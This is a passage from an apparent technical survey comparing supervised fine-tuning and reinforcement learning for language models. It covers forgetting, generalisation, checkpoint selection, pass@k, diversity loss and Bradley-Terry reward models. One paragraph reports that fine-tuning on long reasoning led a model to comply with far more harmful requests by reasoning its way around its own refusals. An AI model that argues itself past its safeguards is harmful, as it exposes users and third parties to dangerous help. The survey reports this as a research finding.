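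That cannot be the whole explanation, because these RL runs had no KL penalty and so nothing explicitly tied them to the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. For example, a model might answer a prompt correctly with A 50% of the time and B 10% of the time, and wrongly with C 40% of the time. If training removes C and keeps A and B in proportion, the model is always right, and its KL divergence from the old policy is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to imitate a dataset in which every answer is B, it is also always right, but the divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. RL samples A five times as often as B, so it mostly strengthens A, while SFT moves the model toward the answers in its dataset, even if the model rarely gave them before.

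The gradients show the same thing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the SFT update for an example answer $y^*$ as an RL update:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero for every answer except the example, where it equals one divided by the model's probability of giving that answer. If the model would give the answer once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1,000. This cancels out the answer's rarity, so SFT can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever write. In RL, the same answer would appear in one sample in a thousand and have little influence on the average update.

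To test whether drift explains forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. They also built a toy problem small enough to train to convergence. They took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Whichever training method they used, forgetting of the clothes followed the same curve when plotted against drift, and a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71, which they attributed to noise in estimating accuracy and divergence. The correlation is still useful because a team can measure drift on the new task without the old training data.

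In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which always-correct labels were closest to the original network's behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The answers a model trains on therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm. Another possible explanation, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to a concurrent paper by Song Lai and colleagues, is that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. But Shenfeld's group found that a simple on-policy method without negative examples also drifted less than SFT.

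Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise found that models trained with REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, could forget as little as those trained with GRPO. The way an algorithm computes the advantage mainly affected how much the model improved on the new task. They also tested methods that take less compute than sampling new answers at every step. Fine-tuning on new answers generated at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts) was enough to reduce forgetting, and so was SFT on answers saved from an RL run.

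One of their results is hard to explain with the drift account. Fine-tuning only on answers from the initial policy (Self-SFT) caused severe forgetting, even though the correct answers among a model's own samples should follow a distribution close to the ideal one in the toy problem. A plausible reason is that several passes over the same few answers teach the model those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from, whereas RL keeps drawing new ones.

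### A changed rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the debate its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it after changing a rule stated in the prompt. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The model received some SFT before RL. During RL, a program checked its answers and the model could revise them.

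| Test under the changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of single steps that were correct.

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score, but SFT's collapse accounts for more of the gap than RL's gains do. The collapse looks more like forgetting than a failure to generalise. Before this training, the model already got four out of five steps right with "left" and "right", so it understood the changed rule. Its accuracy fell to 1.3% after SFT, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for.

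*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" were then tested with prompts that renamed the moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on correct moves without any reasoning, solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with new ones. In a fake version of the test, the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words, and the model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play, but it ignored the instruction naming the moves, which had never varied in training.

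To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the instruction. For each training example, they picked four random words as the names of the moves and gave their meanings in the prompt. They also tried example answers that include reasoning. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with the range across the three renamed versions. The harder puzzle has a larger grid and two boxes instead of the one used in training.

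| Training | Original names | Renamed moves | Harder puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varying the names in the training prompts fixed the renaming problem but didn't help with harder puzzles, which needed reasoning in the training data. The evidence that SFT then beats RL is weaker. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had already trained with RL on each task, and they picked every method's best checkpoint by its average test score. Their Sokoban reward required the expert's exact move, although another move may also lead to a solution. With Llama-3.1-8B, the RL run reached only 43% on the original puzzles, so it was a poor baseline.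 The study does show that an SFT model can fail on a reworded instruction because its training prompts never varied.

### Judging SFT too early

A study can also make SFT look worse than it is by stopping training too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They trained for eight epochs, or 640 updates, and tested the model on other subjects along the way. Averaged over three random seeds, accuracy on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 37.5% to 15.5% after 20 updates and then climbed to 54.5%. Instruction following on IFEval fell from 64.2% to 35.6% and ended at 68.4%. A single-epoch run, which copied the protocol of earlier studies, left IFEval at 54.3%, which would have looked like lasting damage.

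Answer length followed a similar course. The average answer to a coding problem grew from about 800 tokens to 21,400 by update 40, and later shrank to 12,600. Early on, the model had picked up the look of long reasoning but followed unproductive paths. If answers are still getting longer, it may therefore be too early to judge a run. Repetition also helped. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, training on 2,500 examples eight times each gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, against 46.8% for 20,000 examples used once.

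The recovery depended on the data and the model. Training on human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems left coding accuracy at 20.4%. Training on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised accuracy on competition maths from 14.7% to 41.7%, so the model had learned something like a habit of trying, checking and backtracking that also helped outside the game. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse at coding even after eight epochs, and its answers stayed long.

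Training on long reasoning also made the 14-billion-parameter model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful requests, and the share it fully complied with, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When they trained on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning, the share was 23.3%. They also used a phrase-matching detector to find responses in which the model talked itself into answering, for example by deciding that a request was educational. These rose from 6.3% of responses before training to 67.3% after training on long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat its own refusal as another obstacle to work around. The experiment compares two kinds of SFT data, so it is not evidence that RL on long reasoning would be safer.

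Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT reached 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, and the better of two RL runs reached 44.0%. The gap was wider in competition maths, at 66.0% against 19.7%. But the SFT model could copy a larger model's reasoning, while the RL model could learn only from its own attempts, graded by a program. Ren and colleagues did not match total compute, and they warn against reading the result as a general ranking.

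### Matching the number of answers

RL usually trains on many more answers than SFT does. In a typical comparison, both methods use the same prompts, but SFT trains on one correct answer to each while RL may train on eight, both right and wrong. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to correct for this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, using GRPO for RL with a program to check the answers, and measured the average score on 12 benchmarks outside maths. For SFT, they varied the number of answers and the model that wrote them, which was either the larger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model.

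| Training | Answers | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per prompt from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per prompt from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, 90% RL-trained and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
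| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |

With the same number of answers, SFT matched RL, and the 90/10 mix scored 0.6 points higher. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference, and each result comes from a single training run. It is therefore safer to describe the mix as level with RL than as better. On a newer base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mix was 50/50, and it scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL.

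Adding about 98,600 wrong answers to the 39,623 correct ones improved the results of SFT. Two language models judged that 82% and 91% of a sample of the wrong answers had mostly sound intermediate steps. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because three passes over the correct answers alone used a similar amount of compute and did worse. Hou and colleagues think the benefit comes from rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the answers and found 138 kinds. One answer per prompt from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight answers covered 132.

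However, the source of the answers mattered even more than their number. Going from one answer per prompt to the full number used in RL added 5.0 points with the RL-trained model's answers and 1.8 with Qwen3-14B's. At the full number, the gap between the two sources was 7.0 points. The successful recipe therefore needed an RL run to produce its data, but it shows that imitation can pass on what RL has found, much as SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs preserved old skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

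Some of RL's edge over SFT may also come from an automatic choice of problems. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap with RL. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised better when they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL than when they used the larger set.

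The benchmark average may also partly reflect answer format rather than general reasoning. Three of the 12 tests account for about eight of the ten points that RL gained over the base model, while several others hardly changed. On one of the three, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Bad reasoning alone could hardly produce a score as low as 1.1%, so the scoring program probably could not find the model's answers.

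### Acquiring a skill and keeping old ones

These studies mix the question of how well a method teaches new skills with that of how well it preserves old ones. The evidence that RL is inherently better at teaching new skills has not held up well. Gains from SFT carried over to other subjects when the prompts varied, the example answers included sound reasoning, training ran long enough and the base model was strong enough. The evidence that RL better preserves old skills is stronger, and on-policy data is the best-supported reason. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure retention and start from instruction-tuned models. They started from base models, which have less assistant behaviour to lose, and this may partly explain why their results are more favourable to SFT.

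The choice then depends on what a team has. If a stronger model can supply good solutions, SFT is an efficient way to teach a skill, and a small model may never find those solutions by itself. If the team has only a program that checks answers, it can use RL. When the model already does many things well, it is safer to train on answers close to its own, whether they come from RL or from SFT on samples refreshed every epoch. Either way, measuring the drift on the new task takes little work.

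A fair comparison of the two methods should match, or at least report, the following:

- the starting checkpoint, including any instruction tuning or earlier SFT
- the prompts, how much their wording varies, and which problems each method ends up learning from
- the number of different answers, counting wrong ones, and which model wrote them
- the compute for generating answers as well as for training on them, including the cost of any RL run that produced the SFT data
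- the effort spent on tuning each method, with checkpoints chosen on data outside the test
- the stage of training, preferably with scores along the way in place of one final checkpoint
- the level reached on the new task, since a model that learned less will usually have forgotten less
- the answer format, so that a parsing failure does not count as a reasoning failure

Each result also needs several random seeds, and the tests should cover refusals and instruction following as well as the new skill.

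### From verifiable to learned rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards. Programs checked the card games, directions, puzzle moves and maths answers, and none of these comparisons used an RL reward based on human preferences. The argument about on-policy data does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it should apply at least in part to RLHF. But RL with a learned reward can also cause forgetting: InstructGPT got worse on several academic tests despite its KL penalty.

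The experiments on acquiring skills are harder to transfer to open-ended requests. Hou and colleagues could sort answers into right and wrong before choosing how many of each to imitate, but answers to open-ended requests have only a reward model's score. SFT on the highest-scoring answers would also imitate those that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Using equal numbers of answers for SFT and RL would not be enough to make the comparison fair, because both could over-optimise the learned score.

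## Choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint from which RL starts

Most pipelines run SFT before RL, so a team must choose which fine-tuned model to start from. It can stop SFT early or late, pick one dataset over another, or skip SFT and run RL on the base model. The checkpoint that scores highest after SFT is often not the best one after RL, because some checkpoints gain much more from RL than others. Advice about SFT alone may not apply when RL follows. Ren and colleagues found that training on long reasoning helped only after several epochs, but a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for RL.

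### Predicting the score after RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO on maths problems with verifiable rewards. In one set of experiments, they drew the SFT examples from a single source and varied the number of examples and epochs. In the other, they kept the training procedure fixed and varied the data, using the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. They ran RL at least four times for each recipe and kept the best result, measured as average pass@1 on seven maths benchmarks.

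In one linear fit on one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL ($R^2 = 0.43$). Lines fitted to a random half of the Llama checkpoints predicted the other half with an average $R^2$ of 0.57, but the value varied widely from one split to the next.

The cases where a higher score after SFT did not lead to a higher score after RL are more informative than the average. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving through four epochs of SFT on the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving at two. SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score well above the base model's but lowered its score after RL. Training on the shortest solutions gave quick gains during SFT, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but it produced a worse final model than training on a random sample.

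Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out SFT examples, which starts to rise when a model overfits, even while its benchmark score is still improving. The other is pass@64. To estimate it, they sampled $n = 256$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random choice of $k = 64$ would include at least one of them:

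$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem with four correct answers out of 256 has a pass@1 of 1.6% and a pass@64 of about 69%. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the checkpoints, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
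| Choice of data | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of data | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Researchers cannot use held-out loss to compare different datasets, because the loss also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the held-out examples. Qwen3 is missing from the table because its final scores were too close together to rank.

Pass@64 can distinguish between models with the same pass@1. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves each problem in half of its attempts. Pass@64 is 50% for the first model and practically 100% for the second. If GRPO samples eight answers per problem, the first model learns nothing, because its answers to any one problem are all right or all wrong. More than 99% of the second model's groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so it can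 learn from them.

### How long to fine-tune

Stopping fine-tuning too early can also be a mistake. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, wrote biographies of invented people so that no model could already have seen the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two separate skills: recalling facts from the biographies it had trained on, and reading new facts from a passage in the prompt. RL then rewarded correct answers to questions that required both skills. For example, the passage might name a company's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who her business partner was and what he did for a living.

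They started RL from four checkpoints. RL gave poor results on every test when it started after 1,000 steps of SFT (training loss about 0.44). It gave much better results when it started after 2,000 steps (loss 0.16), although that checkpoint's own score on the combined questions was only moderately higher. Results peaked at around 3,000 steps. By 4,000 steps the model had nearly memorised its training data (loss 0.0004), and the RL results changed little.

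That last result conflicts with one for a 30-billion-parameter model in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026). RL collapsed from the checkpoints at epochs 1 and 16 but worked from the one at epoch 8, even though epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8. One likely reason is that the biography answers came from templates and contained no mistakes, so memorising them was harmless, whereas solutions that call tools contain noise that a model can also memorise. Each study tested only three or four starting points, too few to locate the best stopping point precisely. Kang and colleagues do offer a rule of thumb for a fixed budget, since two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them in most of their experiments, both before and after RL.

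### The skills a starting model needs

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the content of the SFT data had a larger effect than the length of SFT. A model trained with SFT on the combined questions scored 90.3% on familiar chains of relations, but 18.4% when a question involved a relation absent from the training questions. A second model, trained with SFT on the two separate skills, scored only 35.2% on familiar chains and 24.1% on unfamiliar relations. RL on 12,800 combined questions raised these scores to 73.1% and 50.9%. As a control, the researchers gave other models just enough combined questions to match the second model's score before RL, and those models gained almost nothing from the same RL. However, SFT alone on a mixture of the separate and combined questions reached 43.3% on unfamiliar relations, so some of the improvement over 18.4% comes from the mix of data and does not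 need RL.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that operate a computer's command line. Two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on a narrow set of skills and one on a diverse set, scored about the same after SFT, but the version trained on diverse skills scored much higher after RL.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to predict the effect of RL from two measurements of the starting model. The first, full-solution support, is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, which Qu estimates with pass@k. The second, primitive coverage, is whether the model can carry out each step when told which step to do, scored by its weakest step. If both are high, RL should make existing solutions more frequent. If the model can do the steps but rarely completes a solution, its problem is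 composing them. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs more supervised training before RL.

Qu tested this on two operations applied to five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, with at least one F and one G, and a program checked every intermediate string. The table shows selected results, averaged over three RL runs.

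| Model | SFT data | Pass@1, before → after RL | Pass@64, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 100 sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 300 sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only, 300 sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 50.0% |

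Qwen3 had fully mastered both operations, but this did not help it until it had seen some complete sequences. Gemma is only an apparent exception, because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for RL to build on. A team should therefore measure pass@k on the prompts it will use for RL as well as on held-out problems.

The fourth row fits the theory poorly because that model failed when asked to perform G alone, yet it used G correctly inside sequences and improved with RL. Qu accepts that the experiments do not establish that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

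*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that after SFT on tasks of depth one, the model solved none of 500 depth-two tasks with 512 attempts at each. Four configurations of GRPO left pass@64 at 1% or below. Partial credit for correct sub-expressions changed the model's attempts but did not help it solve more tasks. Training on some supervised examples of the deeper tasks would be a better use of compute than further RL.

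### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Running RL directly on a base model removes the risk of choosing a bad fine-tuned checkpoint. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied SFT, RL, or SFT followed by RL to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. The reward depended on the final answer to maths problems. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL. RL alone also left scores on six non-maths benchmarks roughly unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

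On the harder MATH benchmark, however, RL alone lagged behind SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining. Some RL runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and the GSM8K figures exclude them. The main comparison also used only one solution per problem for SFT. When SFT used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1.

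At the other end of the scale, *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a base model with a trillion parameters. The first stage reached 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. RL had made the answers very long, however, and training was becoming unstable. The team took the shortest correct solution to each problem, cut the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. That checkpoint scored 88.1%, and another round of RL from it reached 92.5%. SFT was therefore still in the pipeline, but its examples came from the model's own RL run. (A program checked answers early on, and a judge model compared them with reference answers once the problems became harder.)

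A smaller model may gain more from fine-tuning on an RL-trained expert's solutions than from RL alone. The 104-billion-parameter version reached 78.0% with this fine-tuning and 65.3% with RL alone.

For agents, skipping SFT often fails because the model cannot yet use the interface. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL on search tasks without prior SFT produced fewer validly formatted actions and more answers that hit the length limit. In the terminal-agent study, RL on the base model gave the worst results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a short SFT run before RL to test the data, tokenizer and training code, because their bugs are much harder to find once RL has started.

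### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The choice of checkpoint would matter less if RL could teach a model whatever it lacked. Researchers disagree about whether it can, and most of their evidence comes from pass@k results.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before RL, the model solves five of them 60% of the time and the other five 5% of the time, so pass@1 is 32.5%. In 64 attempts, it is almost certain to solve each easier problem and solves each harder one with probability $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$, so pass@64 is 98%. RL then raises the success rate per attempt to 90% on the easier problems and lowers it to 1% on the harder ones. Pass@1 rises to 45.5%, but the chance of solving each harder problem in 64 attempts falls to $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$, so pass@64 falls to 74%. With three or more attempts per problem, the original model has a higher pass rate than the RL-trained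 one.

Real models behave similarly. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a program that checked answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@64 fell from 94.0% to 91.0%. The original model scored higher than the trained one when both were given eight or more attempts.

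In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover across model families in maths, coding and visual reasoning. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve almost all the problems that the RL-trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often, while distillation from a stronger model adds new ones.

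They checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that it got right, they found at least one answer with correct reasoning. They have weaker evidence that the base model would already write the RL model's solutions, because they measured the probability the base model assigns to those solutions for only two competition problems.

Recent work supports them, at least for short runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL fixed 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had got wrong with its single most likely answer, but the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a solution as new only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets every one wrong, and finds that such cases are rare. Some of these are probably not new, since a model that solves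 a problem 5% of the time still fails all eight attempts about two times in three.

Chen and colleagues, however, argue that falling pass@256 can hide real gains. During RL, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes are chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, using a reward of −1 for each wrong answer so that the updates did not vanish. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. In the biography experiments too, the model trained on separate skills stayed well behind its RL-trained version even at 512 attempts, whereas the model trained on combined questions caught up with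 its RL-trained version by 32 attempts.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the SFT stage. In their runs, RL on the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. SFT cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' maths models had no SFT stage and still fell behind at large $k$. Bansal's models also started out much weaker, and SFT had already raised pass@32 so much that the two routes ended at similar levels. In *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose early in RL and then levelled off while pass@1 continued to climb, which suggests that timing matters. Some of the early rise may come from learning the answer format, which the reward also covered.

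Correct final answers can also overstate the starting model's reasoning ability. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a model before RL answered 48% of 50 hard problems correctly at least once, but a judge model found valid reasoning for only 16%. With a reasoning limit of 16,000 tokens, the same model came close to its RL-trained version at large $k$, so part of the apparent gap came from the test settings.

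Qu's account reconciles many of these results. When the model already produces complete solutions readily, RL mostly makes them more frequent. When complete solutions are rare but the model can carry out the individual steps, RL can also raise pass@64, as it did for Qwen3 after 100 example sequences. No finite sample can distinguish an impossible solution from a very improbable one, so the argument over whether an ability is new may never be settled. A team choosing a checkpoint only needs to know whether the model will produce the solution often enough during RL for training to reinforce it.

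### Loss of diversity

SFT can widen or narrow the range of a model's answers, depending on the training examples. In Bansal and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, SFT on about 23 solutions per problem gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL on the base model, while SFT on one solution per problem only matched RL.

RL narrows the range of methods a model uses even when the reward treats all correct answers alike, because the methods the model already favours get the most reinforcement. In Chen and colleagues' runs, validation accuracy had mostly stopped improving by epoch 5. On two hard benchmarks, continuing training to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

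Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduces the diversity of a model's answers. With a learned reward, the objective itself can cause this. If the reference model gives two good answers equal probability and a verifiable reward scores both as 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps them equally likely. But if a reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.5 and the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the second answer $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as the first, even though people may have preferred it only slightly.

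Low entropy (a more concentrated distribution over next tokens) is a poor warning sign of a bad starting point. Between 3,000 and 4,000 steps of SFT, the entropy of Cheng and colleagues' model fell by almost half without harming the later RL. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of an RL-trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$, because random variation in wording does not restore a lost solution method. Adding a KL penalty did not help in their test either, as pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

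Stopping RL early preserves more of the base model's pass@256. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a method that gives correct answers less weight. On Minerva, the base model had a pass@1 of 24.4% and a pass@256 of 80.9%. The figures were 36.0% and 79.4% after five epochs, and 38.9% and 77.9% after 20. A team that plans another round of RL may prefer the five-epoch model despite its lower pass@1.

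For open-ended requests, no program can count the correct answers among 64 samples. The nearest substitute is the highest reward-model score among them, but people or a separate judge would have to check whether the top-scoring answers are good and how much they differ from one another.

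## Fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. It assumes that a single score for each answer can account for those choices, but real choices can break that assumption in several ways. Critics have proposed models that compare answers without scoring them, but these fix only some of the problems.

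### From choices to scores

To collect the data, a team samples two answers to a prompt and records which one a person prefers. The reward model is a language model whose output layer the team has replaced with a scalar head, a layer that outputs one number. It reads a prompt $x$ together with an answer $y$ and returns the score $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

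where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into the predicted probability of the choice the person made.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
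| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair changes the scores. The slope is almost three times as steep for a pair the model gets wrong by one point as for a pair it gets right by one point.

Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing in the table, so a score of 2 on one prompt does not necessarily mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, but applying the same shift to every prompt cannot make scores comparable across prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that, as a result, no threshold on a Bradley-Terry score reliably separates good answers from bad ones.

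Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that training only the scalar head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. A feature that both answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out, so the comparisons provide no information about its value.

If 75% of people prefer one answer, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. When a pair has just one label, though, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a network that memorises its training pairs becomes overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem when they shuffled all their pairs into one dataset. An answer ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also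 let the network process each answer only once.

### Why teams collect pairs

Teams collect comparisons largely because people find judging answers easier than writing them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that this also holds for the AI models that increasingly supply the labels.

Pairwise comparisons also avoid some problems with rating scales, which people use inconsistently, as Casper and colleagues noted. Suppose one annotator gives good answers a 5 and bad ones a 3, while another gives them a 3 and a 1. Pooling the ratings would give the first annotator's bad answers the same score as the second's good ones, but in a direct comparison both annotators would choose the same answer. Some teams also ask how strongly annotators prefer the answer they chose, but usually keep only the choice for training.

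A choice between two answers shows only which one is better, and both may be wrong. The textbook recommends comparing answers from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because models write differently and the reward model will have to score the answers of the model being trained. Most of the answers compared for InstructGPT came from its supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO.

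The labels can come from people, a judge model or a program. For maths, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters", a team can sample one answer with the instruction in the prompt and one without it, then label the first as chosen if a program confirms that it complies. The loss is the same in each case, but the reward model learns to predict the labels that its particular source would give.

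### Annotator agreement and model accuracy

InstructGPT's reward model predicted its training contractors' choices about 73% of the time, roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another. Researchers in earlier work on summaries agreed with one another at about the same rate. A second group of InstructGPT contractors, hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3% of pairs. Because the reward model's accuracy about matched the training contractors' agreement rate, it may seem to have reached the limit of possible accuracy.

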